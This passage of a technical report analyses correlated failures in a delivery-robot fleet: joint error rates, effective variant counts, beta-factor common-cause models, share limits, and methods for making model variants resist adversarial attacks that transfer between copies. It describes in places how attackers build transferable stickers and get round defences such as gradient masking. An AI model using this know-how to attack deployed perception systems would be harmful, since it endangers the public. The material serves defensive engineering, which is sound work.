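With 1,000 images, the estimates for A and B are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.9% to 5.4% for the joint error rate and about 0.24 to 0.43 for the correlation. Klein and colleagues recommend calculating such intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Klein and colleagues applied this method to published comparisons of image classifiers and found that many of the reported differences between models were too small to be statistically significant.

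Measuring shared errors takes a much larger test when the models are accurate. If A and B each mislabel 1% of images and share 4 errors in a test of 1,000 images, the confidence interval for their joint error rate runs from 0.1% to 1.0%. Klein and colleagues also found that small samples underestimate κ when models are nearly always right, because in some samples one model makes no errors, which makes κ zero.

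Consecutive camera frames make a test look larger than it is. A thousand frames from one robot on one street may contain only a few separate scenes, so the operator should resample whole scenes rather than single frames in the bootstrap. The operator should also check how engineers chose the test images. If they saved only scenes in which A failed, the operator can calculate how many of A's errors B repeats, but not how often B fails on its own.

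Mistakes in the reference labels inflate the joint error rate, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as wrong. Checking 40 shared errors by hand takes about an hour. If 10 of them are labelling mistakes, the joint error rate falls from 4% to 3%.

Rare conditions need a sample of their own. Suppose low sun on wet paving appears in 1% of the fleet's images, and both variants fail on 30% of those images but on only 0.2% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 such images, too few to measure anything. The operator can instead test 500 images from each condition and weight the results by how common the conditions are:

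p_AB = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.5%.

Both variants fail on almost a third of the images taken in such light, which reaches the whole city at once, so the average of 0.5% understates the risk. Operators should report the joint error rate separately for each condition that many robots can encounter at the same time.

Some shared errors can be found without labels, which are expensive. Gorbett and colleagues give language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the false one, whichever it is. A robot operator might try something similar with mirrored images. An obstacle on the left of an image is on the right of its mirror image, so two models that report "left" for both images are both wrong about one of them. The method gives only a minimum for shared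 errors, because models that are consistently wrong never contradict themselves. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove without labels that at least 11% were.

### Counting effective variants

With more than a few variants, a table of pairwise figures becomes hard to read, and it doesn't show how many robots run each one. Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe a meadow where one species of grass covers most of the ground. They calculate an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common and completely different species that would be just as diverse. For a fleet in which variant i has a share p_i of the robots, the simplest version is

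D = 1 / Σ p_i².

The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two robots picked at random run the same variant. If three variants have 70%, 20% and 10% of the fleet, the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and its reciprocal, D, is 1.85. This fleet is less diverse by this measure than one split equally between two variants, which has a D of 2.

This version treats every pair of variants as completely different. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, describe a more general formula that takes similarity into account:

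D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j.

The sum now runs over all pairs, and Z_ij is the similarity between variants i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If Z is 0.5 for the two largest variants, the sum increases by 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, which brings it to 0.68 and lowers D to 1.47.

The choice of Z matters as much as the shares. The operator's five products, with shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, amount to 4.5 effective variants if the operator treats them all as unrelated, but only 1.7 if it treats products from the same family as identical and the two families as unrelated. Measured error correlations are a better basis for Z than either assumption, but any negative ones must be set to zero because the formula doesn't allow them.

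If k models have equal shares and every pair has the same correlation φ, the general formula becomes k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli used this formula for the panel of nine language models. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The general formula belongs to a family that Leinster and Cobbold proposed. A stricter version in the same family depends only on the most typical variant. For shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it gives 1/0.7, or 1.43, and if the two largest variants are half alike, it gives 1.25. An operator worried mainly about a flaw in the dominant variant may prefer this version, since adding many small variants hardly changes the result.

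A fleet can also have a different effective number of variants for each kind of failure. If three variants make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a fleet, and the error correlation between every pair is 0.33, the fleet has 1.44 effective variants against ordinary errors. For attacks, the operator can use the transfer rate as Z, taking the higher of the two directions for each pair. If that rate were 90% for every pair, the same fleet would have 1.05 effective variants, barely more than the 1 of a monoculture.

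## Estimating fleet-wide loss and setting a limit on one model's share

The effective number of variants measures how mixed a fleet is. To decide how much diversity is worth paying for, the operator also needs to know how many robots could stop on the same day and how often that might happen.

### How a small correlation widens the spread

Let p be the probability that a robot fails on a given day, and let X_i be 1 if robot i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each X_i has a variance of p(1 − p). If the failures of any two robots have a correlation of ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p). The variance of N, the number of failed robots, is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, two for each pair:

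Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This ρ compares two robots on the same day, not two models on the same image, so even robots running the same model can have a ρ far below 1.

If p is 0.001, an average of one of the 1,000 robots fails each day, whatever the correlation. The spread around that average depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation between two robots, ρ | Standard deviation of robots failing per day |
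|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 32 |

The fleet has 499,500 pairs of robots, so even a correlation of 0.001, too small to detect by watching two robots, doubles the variance.

Dividing the formula by n² gives the variance of the failed share of the fleet, p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]. A larger fleet shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues use the same algebra for the trades of language models. For their seven models, a single model's variance was 0.021, and the part that adding models doesn't reduce was 0.010. Averaging more such models would therefore cut the variance by at most about half.

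Fleets with the same average loss and variance can still have very different worst days. Consider two fleets of 1,000 robots that each lose one robot a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the first, a shared fault stops 100 robots about once in 100 days, and there are no other faults. In the second, individual faults stop an average of 0.9 robots a day, and a shared fault stops all 1,000 about once in 10,000 days. An operator with enough staff to recover 100 robots can handle every failure in the first fleet, but not the loss of all 1,000 in the second. An operator who assumed that losses followed a bell curve would place that loss about 100 standard deviations above the average and dismiss it as impossible.

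### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations deal with this by giving the shared event a probability of its own. The beta-factor model, one of the oldest ways to do so, splits each component's failure probability in two:

p = (1 − β)p + βp.

The first part covers failures that affect only one component, and the second covers causes that stop the whole group at once. β is therefore the fraction of a robot's failures that it shares with the entire group. When p is small, β nearly equals ρ.

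The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook notes that the model ignores failures of several, but not all, components in a group, though it may be useful when data are scarce. NRC's risk models use the alpha-factor model, which has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. That is practical for three emergency generators, but a fleet of 1,000 robots would need 1,000 parameters.

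Suppose the robots all run one model, p is 0.001 per day, and β is 0.1. A shared cause then stops the whole fleet with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per day. Over a year the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵ = 3.6%.

Suppose the operator instead runs four variants on 250 robots each. A fifth of the shared causes, such as an expired certificate, still stop every robot, and the rest stop only one variant. The daily chance of losing all 1,000 falls to 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002, or 0.7% per year. Each variant also has a daily chance of 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008 of stopping on its own. For four variants, the total is 0.00032 per day, so the chance of losing 250 robots at once is about 11% per year.

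The fifth is an assumption, and no fleet data exist to check it against. The nearest figure may come from a preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause failures recorded between 1989 and 2021. Only about 10% involved similar components in more than one reactor unit. But separate units can have the same design, and a model fleet may well share more.

### When splitting the fleet pays

Splitting the fleet does not reduce the expected number of failures. If each failure takes a robot out of service for a day, the one-model fleet loses 0.0365 × 1,000 = 36.5 robot-days a year to shared causes. A fleet with four variants also loses 0.0073 × 1,000 + 0.1168 × 250 = 36.5. An operator whose only loss from failures is €50 per robot-day gains nothing from the split and has to pay for the extra variants.

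The split helps when harm grows faster than the number of robots that stop. Suppose recovery crews can collect 25 robots an hour. If k robots stop at once, the last one waits k/25 hours and the average one waits half as long, so together they block the pavements for k²/50 robot-hours. If 1,000 robots stop at once, they cause 20,000 robot-hours of obstruction, while 250 cause 1,250.

| | One model | Four equal variants |
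|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing all 1,000 at once | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Yearly chance of losing one variant's 250 at once | Does not apply | 11% |
| Expected robot-days lost to shared causes per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Longest wait for a crew after the worst event | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Longest wait after losing one variant | Does not apply | 10 hours |
| Expected robot-hours of obstruction per year | 730 | 292 |

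Four variants reduce the expected obstruction by 60% if they are as reliable as the single model. If the extra variants had more flaws, the split would still reduce obstruction until shared failures became 2.5 times as frequent. The same reasoning applies to support staff, because a queue for help also grows with the square of the number of robots that join it at once.

Harm sometimes grows more slowly than the number of robots that stop, and in those cases splitting the fleet increases the expected harm. For example, California's regulator barred all of Waymo's cars from the freeways even though only a few had driven into closed lanes. If a city would suspend the whole delivery service after any stoppage of 200 robots or more, splitting the fleet into four variants would raise the yearly chance of a suspension from 3.6% to about 12%. The operator should then reduce the number of shared failures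 rather than their size, or agree with the city beforehand that unaffected variants may keep running.

### From a tolerable loss to a share limit

A share limit is the largest fraction of the fleet that one variant, or one family of near-copies, may occupy. If the operator can tolerate L robots stopping at once in a fleet of n, the limit is

s = L / n.

L is a judgement based on conditions outside the fleet. If the crews collect 25 robots an hour and the city wants the pavements clear within 12 hours, L is 300 and the limit is 30%. If 200 robots would overwhelm the support team, L falls to 200 and the limit to 20%, because the tighter constraint applies. A limit of 30% requires at least four families, since three would cover at most 90% of the fleet.

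The formula assumes that a flaw stops every robot that carries it. An operator could set a looser limit by multiplying n by the fraction of copies it expects to fail, but it should have strong evidence that one trigger can't reach every copy at once.

The operator also has to decide how often it will accept a larger loss, because some causes stop every variant regardless of the share limit. It might accept at most a 1% chance per year that more than 300 robots stop at once. The yearly chance is 3.6% for the one-model fleet, which breaks this rule, and 0.7% for the fleet with four equal variants, which meets it.

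A family of near-copies can exceed the limit even when no single product does. None of the operator's five products exceeds 30%, but family A covers 70%. To bring family A down to 300 robots, the operator has to move 400 robots to other families. Family B is already at the limit of 300, so the operator needs at least two new families.

This treats all members of a family as though they always failed together, which may be too strict. A flaw in PaveSight Lite's compression would not affect PaveSight 4. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, offer a way to include such differences. They studied software that controls nuclear power stations and used a version of the beta-factor model in which one component can belong to several groups. Each group w has its own β_w, and the component's independent failure probability is

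(1 − Σ β_w) p.

A robot running PaveSight 4 belongs to three groups: robots with that product, robots in family A, and the whole fleet. Suppose the β values are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, which again add up to 0.1. The yearly chances are then as follows.

| What stops at once | Robots | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaveSight 4 only | 300 | 0.03 × 0.001 per day | 1.1% |
| All of family A | 700 | 0.05 × 0.001 per day | 1.8% |
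| The whole fleet | 1,000 | 0.02 × 0.001 per day | 0.7% |

The chance of losing at least 700 robots is about 2.5% per year, so the fleet breaks the 1% rule. Once no family has more than 300 robots, only fleet-wide causes can stop more than 300 at once, apart from the very small chance that two families fail on the same day. The yearly chance of losing at least 700 then falls to 0.7%, which meets the rule.

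The method counts each event once because it assumes that a group's shared cause always stops the whole group. NRC warns that in its own models, which also count partial failures, putting a component into several overlapping groups can exaggerate the risk. Shorthill and colleagues' method requires every component in a group to have the same p, and the analyst has to scale the β values down if they add up to more than 1.

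Nuclear engineers have also found equipment to be less diverse than it seemed. The NRC notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and two suppliers may likewise fine-tune the same public model. In a common-cause failure at the Sequoyah power station in Tennessee in 1998, the packing that seals the shaft failed in two kinds of pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine. Similarly, two robots with unrelated models may still use the same cropping code.

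### What finance and insurance add

Banks reduce risk by lending to many borrowers whose troubles are mostly unrelated, and bank rules give them some credit for this diversification. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* how much diversification credit a fleet of AI agents should get when the whole fleet runs on one base model. The agents are software that takes actions such as making payments. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

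They conclude that such a fleet has a failure correlation near one and should get no diversification credit. In a simulation with invented parameters, they calculated the reserve each agent would need to cover losses at the 99% level. An agent on its own needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model.

The simulation does not quite match the rule. An agent in the shared fleet needs about a third of what a single agent needs, so pooling evidently helped. Under a more careful version of the rule in a later chapter, the operator counts the common shock in full and pools only the independent part. The robot operator can do this by spreading the 0.9 individual failures a day over the fleet and planning separately for the loss of a whole family. The correlation near one is also assumed, not measured, and is probably too high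 for robots that see different streets.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the tail with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose a common shock costs each agent M with probability p_s, and each agent also has independent losses that average μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent in the worst fraction q of cases approaches

M p_s / q + μ,

provided that p_s is no larger than q. Fleet size does not appear in this formula, so adding agents cannot lower the result.

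For the robots, expected shortfall is the average of the largest simultaneous stoppage in each year, taken over the worst 5% of years. With one model, it is about 1,000 × 0.036 / 0.05, or 720 robots. With four variants, it is about 360, because in most of those years the largest stoppage affects one variant, and in only a few does it affect the whole fleet. Expected shortfall therefore shows the benefit of the split, which the average number of failures does not.

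Insurers face a similar problem, called accumulation, when one event produces claims from many customers. To model it for cyberattacks and outages, an insurer can choose an event such as the failure of a large cloud provider, find the customers who depend on that provider, and add up their losses. The insurer can then simulate many thousands of years with different events and rank the years by total loss. European insurers must hold enough capital to cover a loss they expect to exceed only once in 200 years.

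The once-in-200-years loss can give odd results for a fleet. The yearly chance of losing all 1,000 robots is 3.6% with one model and 0.7% with four variants. Both are above 0.5%, so the measure is 1,000 robots in both cases and shows no benefit from the split. If less than about 14% of shared causes were common to all variants, instead of 20%, it would jump from 1,000 robots down to 250. An operator that uses this measure should also calculate the expected shortfall.

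Insurers also need to know which customers' models are likely to fail together. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, compares models that share training data, input features or a foundation model (a large general model that others fine-tune). On a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated, but only weakly correlated with those of other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among language models fine-tuned on the same financial news. The researchers did not try to make the models accurate, and they trained the image models on only 2,000 pictures, so their results are better evidence of which models an insurer should group together than of how large β is.

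Attackers complicate all these calculations because the chance of an attack is not fixed. Nagaraj and Lee show that a larger fleet can attract more attacks if the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents while the cost stays the same. Suppose an attack on the robots costs €100,000 to prepare and a criminal can extort €200 for every robot it stops. Attacking a one-model fleet brings in €200,000, but attacking one of four variants brings in only €50,000, which is less than the attack costs. If the attack doesn't transfer between variants, a share limit may therefore prevent it, a benefit that the beta-factor model leaves out.

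### Estimating the shared fraction from few incidents

The operator can learn very little about β from its own records. In the one-model fleet, a tenth of all robot failures come from shared causes in the long run, but these failures occur together in a single event about once every 27 years. Five years of records would probably show more than 1,600 individual failures and no shared event, giving an estimate of zero for β. The same records would also be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 0.6 shared events per year, which would make β as high as 65% if the rate of individual failures were unchanged.

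Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the same difficulty, since an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". Even the nuclear industry, which has pooled its records for decades, now has few recent events to work with. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause failures at US nuclear power stations from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which the whole group was lost, fell from 25 to 2. With so few events, the estimates depend heavily on what the analyst assumes beforehand. When Ma and colleagues replaced a general starting assumption with one for each type of component, the starting values for pumps fell by 40% to 70%, and those for strainers rose to two or three times the general value.

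Analysts may also be unsure what to count. They could record the two Waymo collisions with one towed pickup as a shared failure of two cars, or as a flaw that might have affected all 444 recalled cars. NRC takes a cautious approach in a related case, where one component fails and tests show that the others still work. Its analysts may not use those tests to argue that a common-cause failure was unlikely. A robot operator should likewise record flaws that every copy had, even if only one robot encountered the conditions that triggered the failure.

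A checklist can be used to estimate β when there are no data. Shorthill and colleagues adapted one that scores a system on eight points, including diversity, testing and safety culture, and converts the total into β. For hardware, the worst possible score gives a β of 0.3. They raised this maximum to 0.999 for software, because identical copies share all their defects, and replaced a question about physical separation with one about how similar the inputs are. The question about inputs suits robots well. But the result depends on how the checklist combines its scores. In an older checklist, which multiplies 19 scores, a system with 18 poor scores of 0.99 and one good score of 0.1 gets a β of only 0.083.

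A range is more honest than a single estimate. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, replace the analyst's single starting assumption with a set of them, which gives a lower and an upper estimate for each parameter. The robot operator can do something similar with the yearly rate of fleet-wide stoppages. If r is a starting guess worth w years of observation, and the operator then sees k events in T years, the new estimate is

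(wr + k) / (w + T).

Suppose experts think β is between 1% and 50%, which means between 0.004 and 0.18 fleet-wide stoppages a year, and the operator gives their opinion the same weight as five years of data. After five years without a stoppage, the range is 0.002 to 0.09. Both ends have halved, so the upper one is still 50 times the lower. After one stoppage in five years, the range would be 0.10 to 0.19. A single stoppage would therefore change the estimate far more than five years without one.

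The operator can then repeat the fleet calculation across the range. The table also varies the fraction of shared causes that stop all four variants, because that fraction is at least as uncertain as β.

| β | One model | Four variants, 20% of shared causes common to all | Four variants, 50% common to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 17% | 3.6% | 8.7% |

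*Yearly chance of losing all 1,000 robots at once.*

The chances in each column vary by a factor of about 50, so the operator can't confidently estimate how likely a fleet-wide stoppage is. It can still set the 30% limit, because that depends on how many stopped robots the city can tolerate, not on β. Whatever β is, four variants make losing the whole fleet about one-fifth as likely if 20% of shared causes are common to all of them, and about half as likely if 50% are. In the second case, the operator may do better to separate the robots' back-ends or preprocessing code before paying for a fifth variant.

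## Making variants that do not share weaknesses

The robot operator needs at least two new families to keep every family within its share limit. An operator that trains its own perception model can make variants instead of buying them. The methods range from shuffling the numbers in a finished model file to training 50 new networks. Most research on these methods concerns cross-device attacks, which an attacker prepares on one captured robot and uses on the others. A method works if it results in a low transfer rate.

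To attack model A, an attacker works out its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises A's error fastest, and moves the image that way. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, calculate what this does to another model, B. If ε is the size of the change, g_B is B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, B's error rises by about

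ε ‖g_B‖ cos θ.

If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack harms B as much as an attack of the same size built against B itself. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack hardly affects B. Good variants therefore have gradients that point in different directions, although the formula holds only for small changes.

The transfer rate also depends on how much the attacker alters the image. Some attacks stop as soon as A mislabels the image, which leaves it so close to A's boundary that B may still label it correctly. Others make the largest change allowed and move the image well past the boundary. Song and colleagues found that more attacks transferred as the alterations grew.

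This is a likely reason published transfer rates for the same method differ so much. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained copies of a traffic-sign model that differed only in their random seeds, and found that 5.4% to 7.8% of attacks transferred between them. When Zhang and colleagues tested retrained models in 2026, 56% to 70% of attacks transferred, and the rate rose as the attacks grew stronger. An operator should therefore compare any new method with plain retraining under the same attack.

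### Changing a finished model

The cheapest method reorders and rescales a model's neurons, but it gives no protection against adversarial examples. Suppose one layer calculates h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next calculates z = Vh + c. Oesch and colleagues take a matrix P that reorders the neurons and a diagonal matrix D of positive scaling factors, and store these weights instead:

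W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹.

The first layer now gives h′ = DPh, and the next layer undoes the change exactly, because V′h′ = Vh. For a single neuron, this might mean doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones. Any image, altered or not, therefore gets the same scores on every robot, so the transfer rate stays at 100%.

The technique may still slow a thief who tries to read the weights by measuring the chip's power consumption many times and averaging the results. Rounding can make the outputs differ slightly, and the scaling doesn't work with some alternatives to ReLU, such as sigmoid.

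Parameter rewriting does change the function a model computes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use a secret random seed to make a different copy of one trained model for each buyer, without further training. In their simplest version, the copy adds to each label's score a fraction α of another label's score, and the seed determines which other label is used. Suppose α is 0.8 and a sticker has changed the original model's scores for a pedestrian to 0.80 for "pedestrian" and 0.20 for "clear path".

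| Scores for the altered image | Pedestrian | Clear path | Bicycle | Kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1, which adds the pedestrian score to "clear path" | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Robot 2, which adds the pedestrian score to "bicycle" | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0 |

The sticker fools robot 1 but not robot 2. On ordinary images, the top score is nearly always far enough ahead that the additions don't change the label. But a stronger sticker that moved the original scores to 0.10 for "pedestrian" and 0.90 for "clear path" would fool both robots. There are also only 24 ways to pair four labels, so some of the 1,000 robots would have identical copies unless the operator added dummy labels.

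On traffic signs, this version did worse than retraining. Depending on the type of attack, 7.9% to 19.8% of attacks transferred, compared with 5.4% to 7.8% for retrained copies.

A more elaborate version adds scores from a small extra function that compares the image with secret random patterns. These scores change steeply from pixel to pixel, so they create many artificial bumps and holes around the original model's boundaries. An attacker's search tends to end at the nearest bump or hole, and their locations differ from copy to copy. The best design reduced the transfer rate to 0.5% for one attack, compared with 7.0% for retrained copies (the paper's abstract gives 6.5%). For a second attack, the rates were 0.7% and 5.4%. For a third, the design did slightly worse than retraining, at 8.4% against 7.8%. A simpler design with fewer patterns had transfer rates of 13.5% to 28.4%.

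Rewriting adds very little overhead. The best design needed 2 kilobytes of storage per copy and added 0.4 milliseconds to a 3.5-millisecond calculation, while accuracy on traffic signs fell from 95.8% to 95.3%. Training a copy from scratch took about 3,800 seconds on one graphics processor, so retraining a model for each of the 1,000 robots would take about 44 days on that processor.

These low transfer rates apply to an attacker who can only send images to a copy and see its labels. A thief who reads the robot's memory would also find the extra function, and could remove it and attack the original model, which every robot shares. The bumps resemble an older defence called gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker. Song and colleagues warn that attackers who know its details can get round it. An operator who relies on rewriting should test it against an attacker who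 knows how it works.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also suggest using the bumps to investigate attacks. An adversarial image found on one copy should carry traces of that copy's patterns, so an operator with a record of every robot's patterns might be able to tell which robot the attacker used.

VeilNN, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, changes the weights themselves. It works in three stages:

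1. It adds groups of neurons whose outputs cancel out, so the model behaves as before.
2. It adds random noise to the weights, which shifts the model's boundaries differently in each copy.
3. It splits, merges and inserts layers, to make the original harder to reconstruct.

The paper reports that successful cross-device attacks fell by 49% on average and by 81% at best. Because every attack works on an identical copy, about 51% of attacks still succeeded on average, and 19% in the best case. VeilNN did somewhat better than retraining, but its advantage shrank from about 13 percentage points against the weakest attacks to about 5 against the strongest. The altered models also lost an average of 3.3% in accuracy.

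The method depends on keeping the original model secret. An attacker with one altered copy fooled the others 46% of the time, but an attacker with the original fooled them 80% of the time. A break-in at the operator's development server could therefore remove much of the deployed devices' protection.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), from the same group, describes a companion method that may lose less accuracy. It separates each set of weights into a magnitude and a direction and adds noise only to the direction. The paper reports a 44% improvement over the strongest alternative across four attacks and four architectures, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Because the 44% is relative to another defence, an operator can't tell from it what share of attacks still transfers.

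### Retraining with different starting points and settings

Each robot can also retrain a perturbed copy of its model while it charges, as the cars do in Song and colleagues' design. Training continues until accuracy on held-back images stops rising. This took 11 to 18 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. An embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles produced 20 traffic-sign models in 45 minutes.

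The resulting models never leave the car, so an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's servers can't steal them. But the robots would have to carry the training images, which a thief could copy. The operator also can't test a model before it exists, so each robot has to check whether its new model is good enough. Nor can the manifest list the model's hash in advance.

Song and colleagues measured transfer rates of 7% to 17% for models trained from scratch. Models that start from a slightly altered copy of the factory model may well keep more of its weaknesses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could drift back towards the original, and describe the new models as only a "quasi-secret".

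They also trained 20 new models for each of three sets of images and tried the same attacks on all of them. About half of the attacks fooled at least one of the 20 models, so a low average transfer rate doesn't mean that a sticker will fail everywhere in a fleet with 20 variants. In an example they examined closely, the models that were fooled mostly gave labels other than the one the attacker wanted. If this is typical, an attacker will find it harder to make every robot see a clear path than to cause mistakes of any kind.

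Training from scratch with a new seed changes only the starting weights or the order of the training images. It needs no special method, but the resulting models may be less different than their weights suggest. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on the same data tend to arrive at similar solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from different seeds and found that their gradients still pointed in fairly similar directions on average. The gradients of copies made with their best rewriting design were nearly at right angles.

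Varying the hyperparameters takes more work, because an engineer or a program has to find settings that work. Andreina and colleagues built groups of three, five and seven image classifiers, and searched separately for each model's learning rate (how large each adjustment to the weights is), momentum (how much each adjustment follows earlier ones) and weight decay (how strongly training keeps the weights small). The search took two rounds of up to 100 trial runs per model.

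On a standard set of small photographs, groups of separately tuned models resisted many more transferred attacks than conventional ensembles did. A statistical analysis attributed 34.5 percentage points of the improvement to the tuning. Using different architectures added less than one point, which could easily have been chance, and varying the training algorithm made no clear difference. This suggests that an operator whose chip supports only one architecture could still benefit from tuning models separately.

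But each separately tuned model was also trained on its own slice of the images, while every model in the conventional ensembles was trained on all of them. It is therefore unclear how much of the 34.5 points came from the settings and how much from the data. On a second set of images, which showed clothing, tuning had no significant effect, though even the conventional ensembles resisted nearly all the attacks. The smaller slices also reduced accuracy on the photographs, from 94% for a conventional ensemble of seven to 81% for a tuned one.

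Andreina and colleagues also tested only each group's combined answer. An operator wanting to put one model on each robot would have to measure the transfer rate between single models. It should train some of them on the same images with different settings, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the images.

### Training variants to have different weaknesses

Ding and colleagues change what each model learns. They had a related problem in mind, in which a company runs one version of a model at a time and replaces it whenever an attacker steals it. Each replacement has to resist attacks built from all the stolen versions. Their method adds artificial images, called hidden data, to the training set:

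1. They train an ordinary model and look at its features, the internal values it uses to tell labels apart.
2. They choose a combination of feature values that lies outside the range of the real training images.
3. They alter computer-generated pictures until the model gives them roughly those feature values, and label them all with the class they want to protect.
4. They train a new model from scratch on the real and hidden images together.

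The hidden images change the shape of the boundary around the protected class, and a different choice in step 2 changes it in another way. The robot operator might protect "clear path", since that is the most dangerous label for an attacker to produce. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.4% on small photographs and rose slightly on images of skin cancer.

To show why the choice of hidden data matters, Ding and colleagues analyse a simple case in which two models each divide a flat surface with a straight line. A model's attackable region is the area it wrongly assigns to the protected class. The transfer rate from model 1 to model 2 is the area of overlap between their attackable regions, divided by the area of model 1's region. With well-chosen hidden data, the regions don't overlap and no attack transfers. With randomly chosen hidden data, there is an even chance that both lines tilt the same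 way and the regions overlap heavily. As more models are added, less unused space remains, so some overlap becomes unavoidable.

For real networks, Ding and colleagues trained 50 candidates and picked eight, each time choosing the one that best resisted attacks built from those already picked. The average transfer rate between two of the eight was 19% for small photographs, 13% for skin cancer and 2% for faces. In the same tests of an earlier method from 2022, which added random images without optimising them, more than 99% of attacks built from the other seven versions succeeded against the eighth.

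Researchers have also trained models together to make different mistakes, by penalising gradients, predictions or features that are too similar. Because this requires comparing every pair of models, the computation grows roughly with the square of their number. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite experiments with only two and six models. The results can still be disappointing. Ding and colleagues cite one such method that left a transfer rate of 79% between models in a group of five.

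Researchers designed these methods for ensembles, but models that make a good ensemble can protect a fleet poorly. Suppose three models vote on every image, and each sticker fools exactly one of them. The majority vote is always right. If the operator instead puts one model on each third of its robots, every sticker stops a third of the fleet.

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much computing they need. The last column gives the transfer rate for copies retrained from new seeds, where the same paper tested them.

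| Method | Tested by | Main cost | Attacks that transfer | Retrained copies, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | None needed, same function | Almost none | All | – |
| Rewriting, mixed labels | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Almost none | 8–20% | 5–8% |
| Rewriting, secret patterns | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 0.4 ms per image | 0.5–8% | 5–8% |
| VeilNN | Zhang and colleagues | 3.3% of accuracy | 43–65% | 56–70% |
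| Retraining on the device | Song and colleagues | 11–18 passes through the data | 7–17% (models trained from scratch) | – |
| Separately tuned settings | Andreina and colleagues | Up to 200 trial runs per model | Tested only in voting groups | – |
| Hidden data | Ding and colleagues | 50 trained models to choose eight | 2–19% | – |

### Testing a fleet against several captured robots

A transfer rate between two models describes an attacker who has captured one robot. With several, an attacker can look for alterations that fool all the captured models at once, and these are more likely to exploit a weakness that the whole fleet shares. Oesch and colleagues therefore proposed in November 2026 that researchers test diversity at the level of the fleet and report the result for different numbers of captured devices. They have not run the test themselves. The robot operator could carry it out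 like this:

1. Pick k robots at random and extract their models.
2. Build adversarial images that fool all k models, using the strongest attacks available and full knowledge of how the operator made the variants.
3. Try the images on robots outside the captured group and record the share that they fool.
4. Repeat with other random choices of k robots and average the results.
5. Do the same for larger values of k, and plot the share of fooled robots against k.

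A fleet whose curve starts at 5% and stays below 15% for ten captured robots has useful protection. If the curve instead climbs from 5% to 80% by the fourth robot, diversity has mainly added the price of three more robots to the attacker's costs. Oesch and colleagues add that each model also needs reasonable robustness of its own, since diversity does not protect the robot that the attacker has studied.

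The experiment by Ding and colleagues comes closest to such a curve. They built attacks from one to seven stolen versions and tested them on the next version in the sequence. The figures are for small photographs and attacks that had already fooled every stolen version. The filter tries to recognise and block images built against the stolen versions.

| Stolen versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
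|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the next version | 7% | 27% | 36% | 54% | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| With the filter | 2% | 6% | 10% | 21% | 25% | 27% | 28% |

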